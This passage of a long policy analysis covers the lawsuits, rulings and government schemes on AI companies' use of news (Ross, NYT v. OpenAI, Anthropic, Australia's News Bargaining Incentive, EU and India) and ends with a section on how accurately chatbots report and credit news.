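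The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld his ruling on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Montgomery-Reeves described training as an intermediate step towards a competing product and called the use "minimally transformative at best", in passages that TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes.

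Rights holders and their critics read the decision in opposite ways. Kevin Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) gives the Copyright Alliance's view in its title. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court got the merger rule wrong. That criticism has some force, because Westlaw tells its editors to follow the judge's own language where they can, which leaves them few ways to word a point.

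The ruling on originality may be the most useful part of the decision for news agencies. The court held that the editors' work qualified for copyright because they chose which point to cover, which facts to include and how to put them briefly in a text that makes sense on its own. An agency reporter makes much the same choices when writing up a central bank statement.

The ruling gives weaker support to the claim that training a general chatbot on news infringes copyright. Ross's software returned passages from public court opinions and generated no new text, and its only purpose was the same as Westlaw's. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, although lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A chatbot that looks up news to answer questions about news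 resembles Ross's software more closely than a model that was only trained on old articles does.

Ross has gone out of business, but the litigation can continue. The appeal covered only two questions, so the rest of the case goes back to Bibas. Ross may also ask the Supreme Court to review the appeal decision. The decision does not bind judges in New York.

### The book rulings and the Anthropic settlement

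Two judges in San Francisco ruled on the use of books to train chatbots within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup called the training of Anthropic's Claude models on books "transformative—spectacularly so". He ruled separately on the company's library, finding that it was fair use to buy and scan millions of printed books but not to keep more than seven million others downloaded from pirate sites.

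That left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated copies, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The payment was for past piracy and gave Anthropic no licence to train on the books in future, although publishers sometimes cite it as a price for training data. Few news publishers could make a similar piracy claim, because most news articles are openly available on the web, except perhaps where a developer got round a paywall or used a pirated archive.

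In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but mainly because the 13 authors had offered almost no evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He thought authors with better evidence would often win, and wrote that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders". OpenAI counts both rulings as victories, but only Alsup's helps it much, because OpenAI's opponents have spent nearly three years gathering evidence.

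### The New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of its articles to train models and of offering products that repeated or closely summarised its journalism. It also complained that the chatbots attributed false statements to it and that the companies had removed copyright notices. It asked for billions of dollars and for the destruction of models trained on its work.

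OpenAI replied in January 2024 that word-for-word repetition was a "rare bug" and that the New York Times was "not telling the full story" (Rachel Metz, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’*, 2024). It later accused the Times of manipulating prompts to produce the examples. Tests by Freeman and colleagues partly support OpenAI, because models repeated the articles in the lawsuit far more fully than other Times articles.

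Other publishers have since sued, including the owners of the New York Daily News and the Chicago Tribune, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and Ziff Davis. According to Luis Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the news plaintiffs now assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. US law normally sets a minimum of $750 per work for owners who registered in time and choose fixed damages. If every work qualified, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. The real figure could be far lower, because the law treats a compilation as one work, and the two sides can argue over whether a day's newspaper counts as one work or hundreds.

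Stein, who is hearing these cases together, has dismissed several secondary claims, most recently in August 2026, but the central copyright claims remain. Much of the dispute has been over evidence. The Times wanted records of ChatGPT conversations to see how often people received its text. It first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, and the court eventually made OpenAI hand over 20 million with personal details removed.

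#### The motions of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 each side asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial on points where the important facts are undisputed. The Times argued that OpenAI and Microsoft had copied its work at scale to build commercial substitutes for it. OpenAI replied that precedent allows companies to train models on publicly available text and that nobody owns reported facts. It cited studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers do not replace Times articles, and Microsoft made similar arguments about Copilot.

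OpenAI relied on the two book rulings. The Times answered that the writers in those cases had not shown that AI output competed with their books, and that a New York judge must follow the Supreme Court and the appeals court in New York, not trial judges in California. The Times is right about that, but those courts' precedents include the 2015 Google ruling, which OpenAI's supporters often cite. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that Stein could send all or part of the case to trial in 2027.

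The publishers lost one piece of evidence in October. OpenAI complained that the publishers' lawyers had funded a key study without disclosing it. By OpenAI's account, the court granted its motion and the publishers withdrew the study.

#### The Justice Department's statement

Three days before the motions, the US Department of Justice sided with OpenAI in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which Stein may ignore. It mainly argues that he should judge training separately from anything a chatbot later writes. The department reasoned that training reveals nothing to the public, so it cannot replace an article, and that its benefits to people who write, research and invent outweigh any competitive harm. If ChatGPT sometimes repeats an article, the department said, a court can deal with that output on its own.

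The department also argued that compulsory fees would leave only the largest AI companies able to compete and would subsidise "old mainstream media companies". The fees known so far are tiny compared with AI investment, but small developers would also have to pay to negotiate each contract. The argument about small developers is stronger than the one about subsidies, because subsidies have little to do with whether copying is fair.

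The statement leaves out two issues that matter for news. It does not analyse retrieval, the use that competes most directly with newspapers. It also does not address training on pirated copies, as Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI* points out.

The filing surprised officials at the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, according to *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026). In May 2025 the Copyright Office had published a report more favourable to rights holders. The department dismissed the report's reasoning as "threadbare". President Trump had tried to remove the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, who is fighting the move in court.

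ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes a Times spokesman as saying the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies". On 28 September the news publishers filed a 21-page response urging Stein to give the statement "no weight at all". According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026), they argued that the department had written the statement before seeing the evidence and had not engaged with the Copyright Office's report. They also argued that licences already exist and cost little compared with what developers spend.

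Their first point is good, because fair use depends on the facts of each case. Their claim that the department had deviated from the White House's March 2026 AI framework was weaker. The framework encourages Congress to consider licensing systems, but it also takes the position that training on copyrighted material is lawful.

#### OpenAI's supporters and the Wikimedia brief

On 30 October OpenAI published a post with extracts from 20 filings that support fair use, by librarians, law professors, authors, an investment firm, the government and others. OpenAI accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". As Rijo noted, the post mentions no filings on the publishers' side, so the count of 20 does not show how opinion is divided.

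It also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and had asked the day before to file a brief supporting neither party. The foundation thinks training is probably fair use, but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. This distinction follows the four factors more closely than either side's case does. Wikipedia relies on visitors to become its next editors and donors, so the foundation has its own reason to dislike answers that keep people away. But anyone may copy Wikipedia under its open licence if they give credit, so the foundation has less to gain than a newspaper from a ruling in favour of paid licences.

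### Which market harm counts

The parties disagree about two kinds of loss to publishers: licensing fees that AI companies did not pay, and sales lost to AI-generated text.

AI companies call the first argument circular. Anyone who relies on fair use has not paid, so if the missing fee counted as harm, this factor would favour the copyright owner every time. The *Amicus Brief of IP Law Professors* (2025), filed in the Meta case, makes a similar argument that authors are not entitled to a market for copying done as a step towards a transformative use.

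Publishers argue that a market for licensing their work already exists. In 1994, the federal appeals court in New York ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles even though a clearing house sold permission to copy them. The court counted the lost licensing fees against Texaco because a working market for those licenses had developed. OpenAI has signed deals with more than 20 publications, though it can argue that it was paying for more than permission to train its models on their work.

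The same appeals court has also refused to count lost fees when the use was transformative, so whether they count here probably depends on the first factor. If Stein finds that training is transformative, the lost training fees will help publishers little. Lost fees for retrieval are more likely to count.

The table shows how the three trial judges treated each kind of harm.

| Ruling | Does a lost training fee count? | Does competition from the AI product count? |
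|---|---|---|
| Bibas, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Yes | Yes, because Ross meant to replace Westlaw |
| Alsup, *Bartz v. Anthropic* | No | No, if the new text does not copy the books |
| Chhabria, *Kadrey v. Meta* | No | Yes, if authors can prove it |

Chhabria's idea is called market dilution. A model trained on romance novels might help people produce so many new ones that human novelists can no longer make a living, even if no new book copies an old one. Andrew Albanese reports in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (2026) that book publishers have built lawsuits against Google and Meta around this theory.

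The best objection is that copyright has never protected a writer from competition. The Justice Department observed that Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and nobody thinks she owed him money for her own books. In another case, the digital rights group EFF and the technology trade group Chamber of Progress argue more generally that copyright exists to stop infringement, not creative competition (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress*, 2026).

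Chhabria thought that comparisons with human learning overlooked the difference in scale. Didion's years of learning produced one more writer, while a model lets anyone produce competing text in minutes. Copyright exists to give people a reason to write, so a judge can reasonably ask whether they will still have one. Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) similarly argues that a court weighing AI's public benefits must also count what society loses if its sources of information weaken.

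The market dilution argument suits novels better than news. A trained model can compete with explainers and old features, but it has to retrieve articles to answer questions about current events, and publishers can then point to an answer that used a particular article. A claim based on such an answer needs no new legal theory, but publishers need examples in which the answer copied more than the facts.

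### Lawsuits over retrieval

Several publishers have sued AI companies over retrieval. News Corp's Dow Jones and New York Post sued the AI search company Perplexity in October 2024, and the New York Times and the Chicago Tribune followed in December 2025. They object to the copies in Perplexity's index and to its answers, and say that it sometimes attributes invented text to them. In August 2025 a New York judge refused to dismiss the News Corp case or move it to California, without deciding whether the copying was lawful. The publishers' case against Cohere also concerns retrieval, and Judge McMahon let it continue, again without deciding whether the copying was lawful.

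News Corp licenses its articles to OpenAI and is suing Perplexity. The OpenAI contract gives it evidence that permission to use its articles has a price. The novelists who sued in California had no such evidence for their books.

Small publishers often cannot bring these cases. An American publisher has to register its work with the Copyright Office before suing over copying, and many websites never did. Two of them, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI only for removing copyright information from their articles. A judge dismissed the claims in November 2024 because the publishers had not shown concrete harm.

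### Europe

EU law has a text-and-data-mining exception rather than a general fair use test. The exception lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis, unless the owner has reserved that right in a suitable form, such as a machine-readable one.

In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled against a photographer who objected to the use of his picture in building LAION, a collection of data for training image models. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled against the news publisher DPG Media in a dispute with a news-monitoring service. DPG's robots.txt file named only a few AI crawlers, and the court held that this did not reserve its rights against everyone else. A publisher that wants to refuse all data mining in Europe therefore has to state a general refusal rather than list particular crawlers.

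On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled for the German music rights society GEMA in its case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce from simple prompts. The court concluded that the model contained copies of the lyrics and that the copyright exception for text and data mining did not cover them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled against the picture agency Getty Images, finding that an image model that does not store pictures is not an "infringing copy". Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain.

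The courts applied different laws and had different evidence. The Munich court had lyrics that the model had reproduced nearly intact. Publishers could use its reasoning for articles a model has memorised, but not for the great majority, whose wording cannot be recovered from the model.

The case closest to Galloni's concerns came from Hungary, where the publisher Like Company sued Google after Google's chatbot summarised one of the publisher's articles. In 2025, a Budapest court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether such answers, and the training behind them, infringe publishers' rights. The Court of Justice's interpretation of EU law binds judges in every member state.

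### What a win would do to the price of a licence

Suppose a developer could license a newspaper's archive or copy it from the web without permission. In this invented example, a licence would provide clean files that save the developer $2 million, while copying would carry a 30 per cent chance of $20 million in damages, an average cost of $6 million. The developer would then pay up to $8 million for a licence, provided the archive added that much value to its model.

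If the courts decide that training is fair use, the $6 million disappears and the most the AI company will pay falls to $2 million. If they decide the opposite, the company can no longer copy for free, and its limit becomes whatever the archive adds to the model. That ruling would raise the limit from $8 million to $10 million for an archive worth $10 million, but wouldn't change it for one worth $1 million. Publishers thus have more to lose than to gain from a ruling on training, at least in future fees. Experiments by Fan and colleagues suggest that many archives are like the $1 million one.

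If the Times wins, OpenAI could owe billions in damages for past copying, and other developers might pay large sums to settle before their own trials. The loser will almost certainly appeal, so both sides may be negotiating under uncertainty for years.

If OpenAI won on training, much of the market for current news would remain. The Justice Department noted that publishers can sell "specialized access" to real-time and paywalled material regardless of the law on training. But Reuters would probably lose some of its one-off archive income.

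The Wikimedia Foundation favours an outcome in which training is free but reproduction in answers is restricted. This would suit Reuters better than most publishers, because Reuters sells new reports every day. But AI companies could still give the facts in their own words, so what Reuters could charge for a report would depend on how long it took someone else to publish the same facts.

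## What governments are doing about payment for news

On 15 July 2026, six days before Galloni's lecture, Australia's prime minister promised a law that would give journalists control over AI companies' use of their work. His government had not published a draft by early December. In August, parliament passed a separate law that requires the largest search and social media companies either to sign deals with news publishers or to pay a charge, but it does not cover most chatbots.

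### Albanese's promise

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests*, that "writers, musicians, artists and journalists must retain ownership and control of their work". He said no company should build or train AI with Australian news unless the creator controls that use and its price, adding, "Anything less, is theft." He planned mandatory national standards for AI, which would also cover data centres' use of land, power and water, and aimed to bring the legislation to parliament early in 2027.

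Albanese did not explain how a newspaper could control the price of its articles in a model built overseas. He also spoke only about building and training AI, not about AI answers. He said his government will keep putting its disaster warnings and travel advice online for anyone to use, so that they reach people who don't visit its websites. Publishers worry about the same shift away from websites because a newspaper, unlike a government, may lose money when people get its information from a chatbot.

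### The exception Australia refused

Australia has no general fair use rule and allows unlicensed copying only for listed purposes, such as research, criticism and reporting the news, so a company that copied articles there to train a commercial model would probably need licences. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, an economic advisory body, suggested a text-and-data-mining exception that would have let AI companies copy creative work without paying. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled it out that October, as Bannister and Crivellaro reported in *Creatives celebrate copyright protection from AI mining*. In its final report in December, the commission found that licensing markets were already developing and that the law needed no change for now, according to the music industry body ARIA (2025). The government repeated in April 2026 that it was not considering an exception, according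 to the Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026).

This refusal has discouraged training in Australia, but it has not kept Australian news out of models. A country's copyright law generally covers copying within its own borders, so a company can train a model in Texas on Sydney newspapers without breaking Australian law. Australia's main leverage is that AI companies want to build there.

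The companies have leverage too, because the government wants their investment. In September 2026 Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told The Australian that "we will not be able to build a … training centre here" under existing copyright law, as Mediaweek's *OpenAI's Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026) reports. Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, replied, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price."

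### The leaked proposals

On 15 September, independent senator David Pocock tabled confidential documents showing what the government was discussing with interested groups. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options. In one, an AI company that had signed deals with enough rights holders could also train on any other Australian material. In the other, the company would sign with collecting societies, which could license the work of everyone in their industry, including non-members. Under both, owners who wanted to keep their work out would have to "digitally protect" it.

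Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokeswoman, called the plan an exception for text and data mining "with an opt-out bolted on". That is only partly right, since an ordinary exception involves no payment and both options require the company to pay somebody. But both options contradict Albanese's promise of control, because a small newspaper that failed to opt out would have its articles used at a price others had negotiated.

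AI companies have a practical argument for such schemes, because no developer can bargain with every copyright owner in a country. According to AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026), Anthropic was reportedly offering a pool of money for content in July if Australia set up a simple way to make overall deals.

Publishers opposed a pool. In October the News Media Alliance (2026), an American trade body, joined other rights holders in a letter warning Albanese that the proposals would "destroy fast-developing voluntary AI licensing markets". The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) objected the next month to compulsory licences and to quotas for licensing deals. A former head of Australia's competition regulator also preferred negotiated licences or court action, and warned of a constitutional challenge, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges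 government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). One likely ground is the constitution's requirement that federal laws taking property provide "just terms". The publishers' argument suits large companies best, because the voluntary market has paid small publishers very little.

On 24 November a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. It did not say how payment would work. The opposition supports finding a new way to pay, while the music industry remains against any change, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). The government expects to have draft legislation early in 2027. If the law follows the committee's wording, a company could avoid paying by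 training its models abroad, as OpenAI does now.

Four days before the committee reported, the law firm Shine Lawyers began looking into a class action against OpenAI, Google and other developers. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, points out that the two efforts conflict. A payment scheme would allow training for a price, while the claimants in a class action would argue that training needed consent. Galloni's slogan raises the same conflict. Compulsory payment would bring Reuters money, but the agency would find it much harder to insist on corrections and attribution if it could not refuse to sell.

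### The News Media Bargaining Code

Australia had already tried to force search and social media companies to pay for news in 2021, when it passed the News Media Bargaining Code. The law made Google and Facebook negotiate with news outlets or face arbitration, as The Verge reported in *Australia passes law requiring Facebook and Google to pay for news content*. It relied on the threat that the treasurer could "designate" a platform, which then had to bargain with any registered news business that asked. If they could not agree on a price, each side gave a panel its final offer, and the panel normally had to choose one of the two.

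This kind of arbitration discourages extreme demands. Suppose a publisher asks for A$30 million, a platform offers A$10 million and the arbitrators think A$18 million is fair. They will pick the platform's offer because it is closer, so the publisher would have done better to ask for A$22 million.

No treasurer has designated a platform. Facebook removed news from its Australian service for about a week in February 2021, until the government agreed to consider existing deals before designating a platform. Google and Facebook's parent, Meta, then signed contracts with most publishers. Rod Sims, who led the competition regulator when it designed the Code, wrote in The Guardian in April 2026 that the deals had brought in about A$1 billion, or roughly A$200 million a year. Sims was defending his own work. The contracts are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money paid for reporting.

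The Code applied only to platforms that carried news. Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals. If the treasurer had designated Meta under the Code, the company could have avoided its requirements by removing news again.

### The News Bargaining Incentive

Australia's 2026 law charges platforms whether or not they carry news, so they can no longer avoid paying by removing it. The law came into force on 27 August and applies from the 2025–26 financial year, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *News Bargaining Incentive*.

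Johnson Winter Slattery's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026) sets out which platforms are charged and how much. A social media service qualifies if it averages more than 5 million Australian users a month, and a search service if it averages more than 10 million. The corporate group must also earn more than A$250 million a year from digital advertising in Australia. A group that meets both tests owes 2.75 per cent of that revenue, but can reduce the charge by paying news businesses. Each dollar paid to a large publisher cuts the charge by A$1.50, and each dollar paid to a small or medium one cuts it by A$2. The platform must have deals with at least eight news groups before it can claim any reduction, and no single deal can offset more than a quarter of the charge.

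A hypothetical platform with A$4 billion of relevant revenue would owe A$110 million. The table gives its costs in millions of Australian dollars.

| Platform's choice | Paid to publishers in deals | Charge still owed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deals | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Seven deals with large publishers | 60 | 110 | 170 |
| Eight deals with large publishers | 73.3 | 0 | 73.3 |
| Eight deals with small publishers | 55 | 0 | 55 |

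The government passes on whatever it collects. Up to 10 per cent can go to grants, including some for the news agency Australian Associated Press, and the rest goes to news businesses according to how many journalists they employ. Presenters and sports commentators do not count. Small and regional newsrooms get extra weight, as do those serving diverse communities. If A$50 million were available and claims totalled 5,000 weighted journalists, a newsroom with 20 of them would receive A$200,000. This formula partly answers the objection Sydney journalists raised after Galloni's lecture, that publishers can take AI money and still cut reporters, because a publisher that cuts reporters will receive less from the fund, whereas a licence fee usually stays the same.

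*Australian parliament approves $215m tax on Big Tech to fund news* (Maguire, 2026) reports that the law could raise up to $215 million a year, presumably in Australian dollars, which is close to what the Code's deals brought in. But publishers as a group would get the full sum only if the platforms refused to sign deals. The platforms could cancel the whole charge by paying about A$143 million in deals with large publishers, or about A$108 million in deals with small ones.

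There is no good evidence yet of how the platforms will respond. The government has told them to finish any deals before their financial reporting period ends, which for Google and Meta is on 31 December.

#### Whether it reaches AI companies

Under the law, a search engine that merely uses large language models to summarise results still counts as a search service, but one that runs solely or primarily on them does not. Google therefore pays on its search business, including AI Overviews, while ChatGPT and Claude are outside the scheme. Google's AI Mode is harder to classify because it works more like a chatbot.

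LINA, an association of small publishers, asked the government to include services such as OpenAI's and opposed exempting companies that sell little advertising, MLex reported. The charge depends on advertising revenue, so even with a new definition it would raise little from a chatbot company that relies on subscriptions.

The law may still indirectly bring publishers some money for the use of their news in AI products. Platforms can claim payments connected with news they make publicly available online, which could plausibly include news in Google's AI answers. Reuters will probably get little of this money, because the payments go to businesses that produce Australian public interest journalism. Reuters benefits mainly if its Australian clients can still afford its service.

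### Canada and Meta's removal of news

Canada copied the original Australian Code, including the arbitration, in its Online News Act of June 2023. Meta responded that August by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram for Canadian users, and the block was still in place more than two years later.

A year into the block, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, estimated that Canadian news outlets had lost 85 per cent of their engagement on the two services. The outlets recovered little of this on other platforms, and their total social media engagement fell by 43 per cent. Almost a third of local outlets had stopped posting on social media. Meta seems to have lost much less. Only about a fifth of Canadians knew about the block.

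Google stayed and negotiated an exemption from bargaining with each publisher, in return for paying C$100 million a year into a fund for them. The government's draft rules had implied about C$172 million from Google and C$62 million from Meta, so publishers got about 43 per cent of that total, which they might have expected to receive. They also lost an important source of readers.

The companies behaved differently because they needed news to different degrees. Facebook users came mainly for friends and family, but a search engine would be noticeably worse without news. A chatbot that answers questions about current events is more like Google, though it could drop Canadian newspapers and rely on press releases, foreign reports or a licensed agency such as Reuters.

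Publishers also have less to fear if a chatbot company stops carrying their news. Chatbots send them so few visitors that losing the links would hardly matter, and some readers might go back to the newspapers themselves. The Canadian experience is a much stronger warning about Google, which still sends publishers a large share of their visitors.

Australia's plan, a response to Canada's experience, would charge a platform even if it carries no news, which makes the charge look more like a tax than payment for use. *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), from the American technology trade group CCIA, calls it a transfer of revenue from mostly American companies and asks for trade remedies to be considered. The Trump administration had reportedly compared the plan to "foreign extortion". In Bloomberg Law's *Australia's Albanese Stands Firm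 on News Tax for Tech Companies* (2026), Albanese defended it by saying that nobody should profit from journalists' work without paying. That argument applies better to Google than to a platform that shows no news. The trade threat is real, since Canada dropped a separate tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

### Opt-outs and disclosure in the European Union

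The European Union already has the kind of text-and-data-mining exception that Australia ruled out, although copyright owners can opt out of it. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these companies. They have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

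In the summary, a large developer has to list the top tenth of the web domains it collected content from, ranked by amount of content. A national newspaper can use this list to tell whether a developer probably copied its work, but a small local site may never appear on it. The developer does not have to name individual articles or list the pages its chatbot retrieves to answer questions. A publisher could therefore learn that a model was trained on its archive but learn nothing about the chatbot's retrieval of its pages, which is the use that loses it readers.

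Neither duty requires payment. An opt-out gives a publisher something to sell only if developers obey it and want the material enough to pay. The News Media Alliance and its co-signatories said in their letter to Albanese that opt-outs in Europe do not work in practice. They were lobbying against a similar system, but the evidence that some crawlers ignore robots.txt supports their claim.

The 2019 directive that created the exception also gave press publishers a separate right to authorise online services' use of their articles for two years after publication. The right doesn't cover links or very short extracts. Google began paying French publishers under this right only after pressure from France's competition authority, which fined it €500 million in 2021 for failing to negotiate in good faith. In March 2024 the authority fined Google another €250 million, partly because it had used publishers'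 content to train its Bard chatbot without telling them.

### Refusing AI answers without leaving search

Google uses one crawler for both its search results and its AI Overviews, so publishers cannot block the overviews without also blocking search. Competition authorities can address this even where copyright law does not help.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025. This lets the regulator set rules for Google's conduct and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. In January 2026 the regulator proposed that publishers should be able to keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in ordinary search results, and that Google should attribute the content it uses. Google said it was exploring such a control.

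The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google was abusing its dominance by using publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. Such investigations have no legal deadline and often take years.

The right to refuse may do little for a publisher that uses it alone. If the Guardian withdraws from AI Overviews, Google can write its summary from the BBC and a dozen other sites, and the summary will still sit above the Guardian's link. Nothing suggests that a site regains the clicks it lost to an overview when Google stops quoting it. The Guardian would also lose the few visits it gets from links in the summary. If most British publishers withdrew together, the summaries on British news would get worse or disappear, and Google would have a reason to pay. Each publisher therefore gains most by staying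 in while the others refuse, which makes joint refusal hard to sustain.

Britain has moved more slowly on copyright. In its 2024 consultation, the government preferred an exception with an opt-out, but in March 2026, after fierce opposition from writers and musicians, it said it no longer preferred this option. The government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* concludes that the economic effect of the existing law is uncertain. Developers say the law limits their access to data, while rights holders say they struggle to control how others use their work.

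### India's proposed compulsory licence

A committee set up by India's industry department proposed a much more sweeping system in December 2025. AI companies could train on any work they had lawful access to, and copyright owners could not refuse. In return, companies that made money from their models would pay a share of their worldwide revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed body. A single non-profit would collect the money and distribute it through groups representing each kind of rights holder.

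Charging companies a percentage of their revenue avoids negotiations with thousands of small publishers, and a start-up without revenue pays nothing. But news publishers would share the money with the owners of films, music, books and pictures. For example, a hypothetical company with worldwide revenue of $10 billion would pay 1 per cent, or $100 million. If news publishers got a tenth of that and 2,000 of them divided it equally, each would receive $5,000 a year.

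India's main technology trade body, Nasscom, dissented and argued for an exception with an opt-out. A news agency has different reasons for concern, because it would lose the power to withhold its archive and the proposal covered training rather than answers about current events. The Indian agency ANI, in which Reuters owns a minority stake, had already sued OpenAI to assert its rights.

### Bills in the United States

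American proposals mostly help copyright owners sue or bargain, and do not set a price. One Senate bill would let owners find out whether a developer had trained a model on their work. Its main sponsor, Peter Welch, said owners should also "get compensated if it was", according to PYMNTS. The bill would help small publishers that cannot afford years of dispute over evidence, but they would still have to defeat a fair use defense to be paid.

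A Senate Republican proposal of March 2026 would have restricted training on copyrighted work without permission. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, objected that it might exempt existing models, "locking in an oligopoly that would control all future AI" (S&P Global, *Senate Republican AI proposal at odds with White House on copyright, liability*, 2026). New developers would have to train on works that are out of copyright, a small and unrepresentative set.

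An older bill, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, would let publishers negotiate jointly with large platforms without breaking competition law. It passed a Senate committee in 2022 but never became law. American publishers who agreed with each other to withhold their work from Google would now risk a lawsuit, and such an exemption would address that problem.

### The case for and against compelled payment

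Supporters of compulsory payment argue that publishers cannot get a fair price on their own. Losing one newspaper does little harm to Google's search results, but a newspaper that leaves Google may lose a large share of its readers, so it has to accept Google's terms. A right to refuse helps only if enough publishers use it, while arbitration can set a price even when no publisher can risk refusing.

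But a publisher may also get a low offer because its articles add little to the product. If an arbitrator used Fan and colleagues' experiment to set the price of news for training, the award would be very small. The bargaining argument is much stronger for fresh reports, which are harder to replace.

The other main argument is that news benefits people who never pay for it. When a reporter exposes a hospital that has been hiding deaths, patients who have never heard of the newspaper are safer. No buyer has a commercial reason to pay for that, so the market will produce too little of it. This is a good argument for public support, but taxpayers could fund it instead of AI companies. Charging AI companies makes more sense where their products take readers away from the reporting they use. By that test, Australia's choice of targets is odd, because its scheme covers LinkedIn but not ChatGPT.

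The usual objection, which the US Justice Department has made in court, is that fees would crush small AI developers. That depends on how the fees are designed. Australia's revenue threshold spares small companies, and India's royalty would grow with a developer's income. Requiring a separate licence for every work would be far harder on a start-up than on Google. The News Media Alliance (2025) answers that publishers should not have to subsidise AI any more than cloud companies should give away computing power. The comparison is imperfect because each hour of computing uses electricity and machine time, while an extra copy of an article costs almost nothing, although somebody still has to pay for the original reporting.

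Large publishers could take most of the money. Park (2026) warns in *Australian laws to make tech companies pay for news will help* that Australia's scheme favours them and leaves small independent newsrooms with little. The double credit for small publishers works against this, but a platform that needs only eight deals can leave out hundreds of outlets. Those outlets may do better if the platforms sign no deals and pay the charge, because the fund is shared out by number of journalists rather than by bargaining skill.

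Government influence over the press is harder to measure. Australian officials must decide which businesses and jobs count as news. The minister can change details of the payment scheme by making rules, although parliament can overturn them and publishers can appeal to a tribunal. Payment by headcount leaves less room for favouritism than grants that a minister hands out, but a newsroom that relies on the fund would still have reason to worry about the government that controls its rules. Governments can also pressure the press without using money. In February 2025, the White House barred Associated Press journalists from the Oval Office and Air Force One because the agency kept using the name Gulf of Mexico.

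## How accurately AI answers report and credit news

Galloni is willing to sell Reuters' reports to AI companies that represent and attribute them properly. In a February 2026 test, the best chatbots correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about the day's news. They did worse without the answer options, and worse still when the question contained a mistake. Every question came from a BBC article, but three of the six chatbots hardly ever cited the BBC.

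### How an answer can go wrong

Some AI answers contain claims that nobody reported. In December 2024, Apple's software for summarizing phone alerts displayed, under the BBC's name, the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this.

Other answers are out of date. For example, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025. Looking up sources before answering is supposed to prevent this, but it fails if the system doesn't search or picks an old page.

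A change of meaning is harder to catch because each part of the answer may have some basis in the article. For example, an answer can describe a proposed law as enacted or apply a figure to the wrong group. Galloni's contracts forbid such changes.

An answer can also credit the wrong publisher. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a question about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta's chatbot attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a video imitating the magazine, and pro-Russian websites had spread it.

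A guide by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, lists other errors in crediting sources, including invented links and wrong attribution of syndicated articles. The latter matters most to news agencies such as Reuters. If an answer links to a Reuters report on a client newspaper's site, the newspaper gets the credit and any visit, but it has paid Reuters for the report. If the link leads to a site that rewrote the report without paying, Reuters gets no credit, visit or payment.

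### False stories and election questions

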